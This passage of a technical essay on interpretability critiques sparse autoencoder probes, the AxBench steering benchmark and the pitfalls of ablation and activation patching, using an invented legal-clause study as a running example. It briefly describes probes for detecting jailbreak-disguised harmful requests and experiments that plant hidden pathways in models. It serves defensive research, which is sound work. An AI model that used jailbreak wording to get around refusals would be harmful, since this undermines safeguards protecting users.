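Their paper also describes a false gain. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic, had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. The researchers took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, and did the same for each dimension of the raw activations in their baseline. This put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a single dimension of a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum isn't very useful. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this baseline performs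 poorly.

They reran the comparison on a random sample of their tasks:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Tasks the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen by validation | Better of last token and attention pooling, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, so the baseline can also use the whole text. This removes more than half of the apparent gain in the second row. The sample is small, though. The paper reports 60 data sets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and no counts out of 60 would produce them. If 46 is right, the last two rows differ by five wins.

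Other groups have reported better results for SAE classifiers, and pooling may not explain all of the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the studies also differ in their choice of latents, classifiers and baselines. It accepts the pooling result as direct evidence only that the baseline matters within that one protocol.

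These experiments used SAEs released up to the end of 2024, and newer SAEs have not changed the findings much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats the available SAEs on SAEBench's probing test but improves on them only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 data sets. Reporting only the SAEBench result would have made the design look much better.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests the same gap on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Logistic regression recovered the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAE's lower score can't be explained by the concepts being absent from the activations. But the probes were trained with correct labels on up to two million activations, while the SAE was trained without labels, so the gap reflects the advantage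 of having labels as well as the SAE's shortcomings.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a lot of work into SAEs, published a set of negative results on the Alignment Forum. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other data sets with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on the model's full activations.

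An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, and single latents did worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalized less well to unfamiliar ones, contrary to the team's prediction. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data. Further training on conversations helped, but not enough to match the linear probe. Part of the loss comes from reconstruction, since a probe trained on the public SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

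The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best have tied it. Replying to this kind of concern in the comments, a team member said that a score slightly below the baseline would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concept.

The comparison also slightly favours the linear probe, because the SAE had helped prepare the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realized that only its harmless prompts contained questions. It fixed such flaws before training either kind of probe. The team thinks it might have found them without an SAE, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues had suspected from one latent that a data set of human and AI text had a punctuation problem, but they then found the same problem by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and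 looking at where it was most active.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but says the probing results alone would not have justified this. It also considered negative results from other groups and known defects of SAEs. It still expects SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE, with every latent meaningful and nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalize better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He would accept a test in which people read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents the probe may use. The DeepMind team partly agrees, writing that they are now much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better. The result is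 therefore strong evidence about which tool to use for catching harmful prompts, but rather weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's concepts.

### AxBench and its partial reversal

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it. It uses 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

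| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

(Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.)

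The two SAE rows show how much matched labels matter. The first latent is the one whose automatic description supplied the concept, and many of those descriptions are poor. Letting the SAE use the same 144 examples as its competitors closes about 90 percent of the gap to the best detector. The 0.695 therefore reflects the quality of the descriptions more than that of the dictionary, and Wu and colleagues blame the descriptions for at least part of the low score. The better latent's score is also easy to overrate, because word counts do almost as well without using the model's activations.

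Missing comparisons are harder to excuse for steering. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method, so a comparison at one fixed strength would partly measure the effect of that strength. Even with tuning, the SAE came far behind prompting and fine-tuning. It did beat the linear probe, which is one of the best methods for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for steering, so whether simple baselines outperform SAEs depends on which baseline is used.

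Later work focused on choosing better latents for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selects latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores on all three models it tested, though least on Gemma-2-9B, the largest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that replacing some top-ranked latents with randomly drawn, lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering, so the usual rankings can miss better sets. But trying many sets and keeping the best one is extra tuning, and a fair comparison would tune the baseline as much.

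*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the most direct answer to AxBench. It matched latents of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best pairs from each site. With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several sites but stayed below prompting.

The LoRA and SAE scores aren't directly comparable. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE was scored on tags that the procedure had kept because some latent fitted them well. These tags also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too, and LoRA might have done the same. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength throughout and that they differ by choosing one for each latent, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen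 did search more thoroughly, trying 20 strengths and 20 instructions per latent, compared with 14 strengths and 10 instructions in AxBench.

Their comparison with prompting is better evidence, because both methods had the same tags and instructions. Most of the gap between them closed on the rating for including the concept, so it is fair to conclude that AxBench underrated what well-chosen latents can do. To show that SAEs match fine-tuning, someone would have to train LoRA, and preferably compute a difference in means, on the same Stack Exchange tags.

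### The defence from discovery

All of these tests begin with a concept the researcher has already named. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position*, published at ICML in 2026, that this explains the negative results. Detection and steering take a known concept as input, but in discovery the researcher wants to learn which concepts matter and can't train a probe for something nobody has thought of. They also argue that SAEs should be expected to lose at detection, because a reconstruction holds less information than the activations it came from.

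One of their two main examples is hypothesis generation. Movva and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, picked the latents that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protest get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases, or using the same representations without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

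Faulty latents do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once researchers get the idea of "protest" from a latent, they can label the headlines for protest directly, without using the latent. Even if the latent missed half the protest headlines, the new labels will show the true relationship.

The distinction doesn't cover every use. Marks commented that he expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one earlier experiment, he and his colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions without using any gender labels. A supervised probe isn't a fair comparison in such cases, even though the concept is known, because it needs labels that nobody has. Deleting gendered words also worked well in that experiment, which Marks takes as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.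 Another commenter doubted that people would often lack the data in practice, given how much effort they could put into collecting it.

### A fair baseline for discovery

A paper that calls its result a discovery still needs a baseline, though the label changes which baseline is fair. The paper could compare its method with clustering, or with a language model that reads a few hundred examples and lists patterns in them, since both also find unknown groups.

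*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs with *k*-means clustering, principal component analysis and a form of matrix factorization, all fitted to the same activations from an image model. The labels for objects in a separate set of images stayed hidden until the evaluation. SAEs were no better at combining accurate reconstruction with sparsity, but their latents matched the hidden labels better. This kind of test can only give credit for concepts that people have already named, so discovering a new concept would not improve a method's score and could even be counted as an error.

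*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests a newer method that needs no training. It gives a language model search tools and asks it for a fixed number of concepts present in an activation. A second language model judges the concepts against the document and human annotations. The agent's concepts scored higher on importance than those from pretrained SAEs, partly because its descriptions were more specific and the SAE descriptions were often vague. The SAEs might therefore score higher with better descriptions. The study doesn't overturn the result of Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE for each data set and judged hypotheses by whether they were predictive.

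Suppose the legal team wants a fair test of which properties of a clause predict a later dispute.

1. Give the SAE, a clustering method and a language model the same 1,000 clauses and dispute records.
2. Take 20 proposed properties from each, and have the same model write up those from the SAE and the clusters in the same style.
3. Label a fresh set of clauses for all 60 properties, without telling the labellers which method proposed which.
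4. Count how many properties from each method still predict disputes, and how many of those the other methods missed.

Testing on the fresh clauses filters out lucky finds. The last count matters most if the team wants to defend SAEs as an extra tool. Six good properties that no other method found would justify the SAE even if the language model had more successes overall. The team should also report how much time and compute each list took, since a language model can produce one in minutes and the SAE needs training first.

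### When a performance win is the wrong demand

Peng and colleagues' other main example doesn't involve an accuracy score. Researchers at Anthropic studied how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers concluded that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and they supported this conclusion with interventions. A linear probe for "rabbit" could have checked the finding afterwards, but someone would have had to think of rabbits before training it. A reviewer who asked whether the probe detects rabbits more accurately would therefore have missed the point.

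Such a paper still needs to compare its explanation with rival ones. For example, the latent might respond to any word ending in "it", or the model might keep many candidate words active and select one later. An experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities helps the paper more than a table comparing classifiers.

Likewise, if the legal team claims that layer 12 distinguishes duties from permissions, a linear probe with 95 percent accuracy does not undermine the claim, and even supports it if the clauses are hard enough to defeat the word counter. If reviewers ask the team to show that its SAE outperforms simpler methods, the team can explain this and report the probe's score. That answer fails if the abstract also says that SAEs offer a better way to find obligations in contracts, because the probe's accuracy contradicts that statement.

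Authors sometimes promise a useful tool in the introduction, then claim only an explanation in the rebuttal. Marks offers a way to judge how a strong baseline affects each claim. If keyword search or a plain classifier works, the task needed less interpretability than people thought. If a probe's *direction* gives the same insight as the latent, interpretability did help, but the SAE deserves less credit. In both cases the original finding about the model can still hold, but the argument for using an SAE is weaker.

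## Ablations that do not support the causal claim

A probe with 95 percent accuracy may show that layer 12 contains information about obligation, but the invented team's title says that language models *use* the concept. The team's only evidence for use is the ablation. With latent 7,041 removed, the model's accuracy at telling whether a clause binds the tenant fell from 84 to 71 percent.

A reviewer who finds the evidence thin may ask for "an ablation study" without saying which kind. If the reviewer wants to know whether part of the team's method improves its results, a table of scores with and without that part is enough. But if the reviewer doubts that the language model relies on the latent, the team has to intervene on the model's activations, which is easy to get wrong.

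### What goes in the activation's place

The later layers need some number as input, so removing an activation $a$ always means replacing it with another value $\tilde a$. The effect is the resulting change in an output measure $m$, such as accuracy, averaged over many inputs $x$:

$$\Delta = m(x) - m(x \mid do(a = \tilde a))$$

The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the same notation. It means that the researcher sets $a$ to $\tilde a$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. There are four common choices for $\tilde a$:

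- *Zero ablation* uses 0.
- *Mean ablation* uses the activation's average over some set of texts.
- *Resample ablation*, also called activation patching, copies the value from a run on another text.
- *Optimized ablation* searches for the value that, in the summary of Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, distorts the model least.

If the search covers all constant values, including zero and the mean, the optimized constant never does more harm on average than either of them, as long as the comparison uses the same texts and measure.

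A toy model labels a clause a duty if $y = s + a - 5$ is positive. The signal $s$ is $+1$ for duties and $-1$ for permissions. The unit $a$ stays between 4.9 and 5.1 regardless of the clause, so it carries no information about duties.

| Replacement | New value of $a$ | $y$ for duties | $y$ for permissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 to 5.1 | about 1 | about −1 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | −6 | 50% |
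| Mean | 5 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Resampled | 4.9 to 5.1 | about 1 | about −1 | 100% |
| Optimized | anything between 4 and 6 | above 0 | below 0 | 100% |

(The accuracies assume equal numbers of duties and permissions.)

Zero ablation halves the accuracy, but only because the later arithmetic depends on the unit's constant value. The drop therefore does not show that the unit represents obligation.

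Miller and colleagues describe a real example of this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Because these are the same for every input, resampling leaves them intact, while zeroing removes them. An earlier study had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods as partly wrong on such models, but its answer key was based on zero ablation, while the methods used resampling. With a key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

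Mean ablation can set a unit to a value that never occurs. If a unit is 0 on permissions and 10 on duties, for example, its mean is 5. Resampling uses a value the unit actually takes, but the size of the effect then depends on which clauses the values come from. If a model relied on this unit alone, values from randomly chosen clauses would lower its accuracy to about 50 percent, and values always taken from the opposite kind of clause would lower it to 0.

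Zero is a more defensible ablation value for an SAE latent than for a neuron, because most latents are zero on most tokens. But zeroing a latent may still create an unusual combination of activations if the latents that normally accompany it stay active.

### How much the choice has changed published results

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that patching results can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. They compared adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words with swapping those words for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". They then restored activations from the normal run and measured how much of the right answer returned. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. A clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had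 taken as a sign of where facts are processed, was barely visible with swapped words.

Zhang and Nanda also found tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism being studied. They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a common task in this literature, in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that feed into them recovered the whole effect after a word swap but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, though they don't call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peaks.

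Miller and colleagues turned to the score that researchers use to judge a whole circuit. Let $D$ be the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of $D$ that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average } D_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{average } D_{\text{full model}}}$$

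The original study of the task reported 87 percent. Miller and colleagues got results above 100 percent and below 0 for the same circuit by changing whether they ablated components or the connections between them, whether they substituted means or resampled values, and whether they ablated every token or only some. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had used the same procedure.

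Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 67 percent, while averaging the two percentages (50 and 200) gives 125 percent. Scores on single prompts varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can look faithful on average without matching the model on many of the prompts.

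A faithfulness score therefore needs to be reported with the full ablation method. But Miller and colleagues' results don't imply that all methods are equally good. A claim about connections requires ablating connections, and a claim about particular tokens requires ablating at those tokens. The remaining choices depend partly on the question being studied. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever components signal that a name comes next, while averaging over similar sentences preserves that information outside the circuit.

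### Values the model never meets

Replacing part of an activation with a mean or resampled value can produce an unnatural activation, even though the value comes from real runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives the patched point $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41 percent further out than the edge of the disc. Something similar can happen for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

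Grant and colleagues also found in experiments that SAE reconstructions, patches along an average difference, and patches along a learned direction all moved activations away from their natural distribution, often while the model behaved as the researchers had hoped. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the unnatural part $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, and $v$ has no effect on later layers. But $v$ can also activate a pathway that ordinary text never does. Whether that is harmful depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer a model may not care which pathway produced the effect, but the legal team does, because its claim is about how the model normally decides.

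One safeguard is to flag activations that lie too far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean, adjusted for how the data vary) exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. This label can't separate spurious effects from genuine ones, since both may be large. The distance cutoff also looks too low, because Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of dimensions. A typical draw from a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution has a distance of about 28, so unless the software rescales the distance, it would flag nearly every normal activation.

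Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations could identify interventions that gave the right answer through an artificial pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and ran 1.4 million interventions. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can be activated by an intervention, so switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. The interventions that relied on a planted pathway to give the right answer tended to be closer to natural activations.

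Their alternative records the range of each unit in the later layers during normal runs that give the same answer, forces the units back into those ranges during the intervention, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This detected the planted pathways well (AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathways pushed single units out of range. Three of the four kinds of pathway were built to do that, so they were an easy test for this method. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some cases but not all. The check is still worth running because passing it rules out pathways that push single units out of range, but it doesn't rule out those that only produce unusual combinations.

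### A direction that works without being used

The best-known example of a misleading pathway comes from patching a single direction. To copy the value along a unit vector $v$ from run A into run B, researchers compute

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

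When the network runs on 1, its hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching in the value from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes them to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the direction carried the input. But the patch gets this result by using variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive.

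The same thing can happen inside a transformer's feedforward block, which expands each activation before a matrix shrinks it again. In GPT-2 small, that matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for information about the order of the two names in the "John and Mary" task using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimizing the effect of patching it. In one feedforward block, patching the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole block increased the logit difference by 8 percent, making the model slightly more confident in its original answer.

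For comparison, they found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The corresponding reductions there were 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 percent, so the effect didn't depend on the ignored part. They consider patches in the residual stream safer, since all later computation at that token has to pass through it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third unit in the toy network, which does carry the signal. Without that unit's ignored part, patching from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains. The test would therefore reject a correct answer. They also point out that the patches in the feedforward block changed at most 4.2 percent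 of the model's predictions, which they interpret as DAS failing to find anything there.

Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same function, so one that consistently moves the logits halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. The toy counterexample is a good reason not to treat the loss of effect alone as proof, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison with the whole block. If the block normally passed on the order of the names, replacing everything in it should have moved the answer in the right direction, unless opposite contributions inside it cancel out.

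In 2026, Liu and Chen tested how often DAS succeeds by relying on abnormal activity. In models with planted pathways that pushed single units out of range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came mostly from those pathways, so optimizing for an effect tends to find whatever produces it. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of pathway-driven successes on GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 percent. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed clear signs of relying on abnormal activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30 percent in one test of subject–verb agreement. That test deliberately kept DAS away from the direction known to matter, and Liu and Chen call the cases candidates.

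This problem is fairly unlikely to affect the legal team's result. The team chose latent 7,041 because it separated clauses, not because it changed the model's answers, so the search did not favor hidden pathways. Trying thousands of latents and reporting the one with the largest effect is closer to DAS, and a team that does this should run the additional checks.

### Reconstruction error in the measured effect

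Interventions with an SAE can also go wrong because the SAE doesn't rebuild activations perfectly. Write an activation as its reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat x + e$. Researchers can remove latent $i$ in two ways:

$$x'_{\text{drop}} = \hat x - z_i v_i, \qquad x'_{\text{keep}} = \hat x - z_i v_i + e = x - z_i v_i$$

The left-hand version also discards the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose the legal model scores 84 percent normally, 77 percent when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 71 percent when the latent is also removed from that reconstruction. Removing the latent accounts for 6 of the 13 points lost, and inserting the SAE accounts for the other 7.

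This matters more because SAE error doesn't act like random noise. Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors are "pathological", and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from that finding. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals. For SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

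According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same passages as smaller ones. So the error varies systematically with the text, and it might be especially large on contracts. In that case, even a drop that occurs only on contracts could come from the error, and a bigger SAE wouldn't necessarily help.

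Common summary metrics, such as "loss recovered", can hide how much an SAE worsens a model's predictions. Loss recovered places the model's loss with the SAE on a scale from zero ablation (0 percent) to the intact model (100 percent). If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.6 with the SAE and 12 after zero ablation, the SAE recovers $(12 - 3.6)/(12 - 3.0)$, or 93 percent. An increase of 0.6 is large for a language model, and the score is high mainly because zero ablation raises the loss so much more.

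The legal team subtracted the latent from the original activation, which kept the reconstruction error and avoided this fault. It still has to interpret small effects cautiously, because the error may contain information about obligation that the SAE failed to capture, and the model can go on using that information after the latent is removed.

### Ablating comparable latents

The team still doesn't know whether removing *any* latent of this size would cost 13 points. A matched random ablation answers that. It repeats the experiment on other latents, chosen at random from those that resemble latent 7,041 in two respects:

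1. They are active on about as many tokens *in the test clauses*. A latent that is common in general text but silent in contracts would do no damage here, which makes it a useless control.
2. The vectors removed have about the same length. On each token that length is $z_i \lVert v_i \rVert$, so the latent's activity matters as well as its direction.

The control latents should come from the same layer, and the team should remove them in the same way from the same clauses. If the team ablates 100 controls and the drops average 2 points, with none reaching 13, the original effect has a p-value of $1/101$ by the counting rule used in the test with randomized models. If the drops average 11 points, the team has learned mainly that ablating latents in this layer tends to hurt the model on contracts.

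Random directions of the same length are easier to generate, but they are a lenient control. Gurnee's comparison shows that a model may barely react to a random change and react strongly to a structured one of equal size, so beating random directions is weak evidence about obligation. Other latents are a stricter control because they share more of the structure of real activations.

Even a good match leaves another explanation, because a latent for "shall" might produce the same 13-point drop. A random sample of 100 latents would probably miss it, so the team has to pick that control by hand. The team should also measure an unrelated skill, such as finding the date in a clause. If that falls by 13 points too, the original latent isn't specific to obligation.

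### Backup components and joint effects

A small ablation effect can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that later parts of a language model, normally inactive, can take over when an earlier part is ablated. The circuit for the "John and Mary" task includes such backup heads.

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit for the right answer, and component B adds nothing while A is working. With A removed, B adds 2. The ablation shows an effect of $3 - 2 = 1$, although A contributed 3 in the intact model. To measure the 3, researchers can hold later components at the values they had in the normal run. This measures only A's direct contribution and misses any effect A normally has through those components. Researchers can also ablate A and B together and compare the result with the effects of ablating each alone.

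Intervening on several layers at once can support a claim about the group, but it doesn't locate the effect in any one layer. In earlier work on factual recall, researchers restored several neighbouring feedforward blocks together and plotted the result as if it belonged to the middle one. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect was typically at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each block separately.

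### More than one output measure

The dispute over 46.7 and 4.2 percent arose because logit difference and the share of changed answers gave such different results for the same patch. Zhang and Nanda found a case in which whether a component was detected depended on the measure. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. After a word swap, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03. A head was detected only if it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027, and one head was missed because it lowered it by 0.022. When all the names were replaced instead, the probability of the right name was 0.0005, and measuring by probability missed both heads. Logit difference detected both heads under both alterations.

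They recommend logit difference for this kind of work, partly because it ignores components that raise the scores of all names equally. For the same reason, it can't show whether an ablation has wrecked the model's output in general, though comparing the full set of predicted probabilities can.

Accuracy has a different weakness. In the toy case, zero ablation made the model answer "no duty" every time, and the legal team's fall from 84 to 71 percent could likewise come from a general shift towards "no". If so, accuracy would fall sharply on duties and rise on permissions, and the latent might only affect how often the model says "yes". Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups would check for this without new experiments.

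### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. Papers often go on to say that the component "implements" or "computes" the behaviour, which is a claim that it is sufficient. Neither property implies the other. If the model answers "duty" only when units A *and* B are both active, ablating either one destroys the answer, though neither produces it alone. If either A *or* B is enough to produce the answer, ablating only one of them changes nothing.

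Miller and colleagues distinguish four ways to test a circuit, which line up with the two claims as follows:

| Input | Intervention | Result that supports the circuit | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ablate the circuit | Performance falls | Necessity |
| Altered | Restore everything outside the circuit | Performance stays poor | Necessity |
| Normal | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Performance holds | Sufficiency |
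| Altered | Restore the circuit | Performance returns | Sufficiency |

The last two rows describe different tests. When researchers restore normal values in the circuit, the signal can still leave the circuit and travel through other parts of the model. Ablating each connection outside the circuit blocks those routes, so it is the stricter test.

A sufficient circuit need not be unique, and Méloux and colleagues showed this with two largely different circuits for the same task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimality condition, under which removing any one component must make the circuit match the model less well. This removes components that don't contribute, but it can also remove backups, so a minimal circuit isn't a full list of the components that can do the job.

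The team has tested only necessity. To test sufficiency, it could take clauses that grant permissions, add latent 7,041's direction at the strength it normally has on duties, and see whether the model starts to call those clauses binding. The strength has to be realistic. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, and a response at that level is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

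### Information that a probe can read and the model ignores

The first unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network also shows why a probe can't establish that a network uses the information the probe finds. The unit holds an exact copy of the input, so a probe can read the input from it perfectly, but changing the unit's value doesn't affect the output. They found much the same in GPT-2 small, where the part of their direction that has no effect on the feedforward block's output separated the two name orders far better than the part that can affect it.

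The information a probe finds can be a by-product. A layer that represents the word "shall" for grammatical reasons will let a probe predict legal duties, whether or not any later computation uses it for that purpose. The model may also use the information for one task but not another. And the direction that best predicts a property may not be the one that affects the model's behavior, as AxBench's steering results suggested.

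Authors therefore try removing what the probe found. For a probe with weights $w$ and a mean activation $\mu$, they can compute

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This sets every activation to the average value along $w$, so this probe can no longer distinguish the clauses. Without $\mu$, the value would be zero, with the same risk as in the toy case. The information may still be present in other directions of the model's activations. In a 2026 *Position* paper, Lin and Liu audited such studies and found that they rarely state their causal assumptions. They list complete removal of the concept as one assumption of probing with ablation.

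Researchers can check this by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still gets 90 percent and the model's answers haven't changed, the experiment is uninformative because the ablation didn't remove the information. If the new probe falls to chance and the answers still don't change, the model doesn't need a linearly readable version of the property at that layer and those tokens. It could still use a nonlinear version, or get the information from other tokens in later layers. So the team should remove the direction at every token before claiming that the model ignores obligation.

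A drop in performance is evidence that something in the removed direction matters, but that something may not be obligation. The obligation direction probably overlaps with the directions for "shall" and for formal language. Lin and Liu cite 2024 work by Canby and colleagues, who treat completeness (removing all of the concept) and selectivity (removing nothing else) as competing goals. Each additional direction the team deletes removes more of the concept, but also more of other properties. The team can track this damage by training probes for other properties before and after the deletion, and by deleting the same number of directions for an unrelated property for comparison.

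### Which answer repairs which fault

Authors who receive this objection usually add one more experiment. It helps only if it matches the fault.

| Answer | Fault it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean and resampled values side by side | An effect that comes from one arbitrary replacement | Hidden pathways that all the replacements activate |
| Matched random ablations | General damage | Related features such as "shall" |
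| Keeping the error term | Damage from inserting the SAE | Information that remains in the error |
| Dose-response curve | An effect that appears only at extreme strengths | Whether the direction represents obligation |
| Forcing later units into their normal ranges | Success through clearly abnormal activity | Odd combinations of normal values |
| Holding later components at their normal values | Backup that hides an effect | Indirect routes |
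| Restoring or adding the component | Necessity reported as sufficiency | Other components that would do as well |

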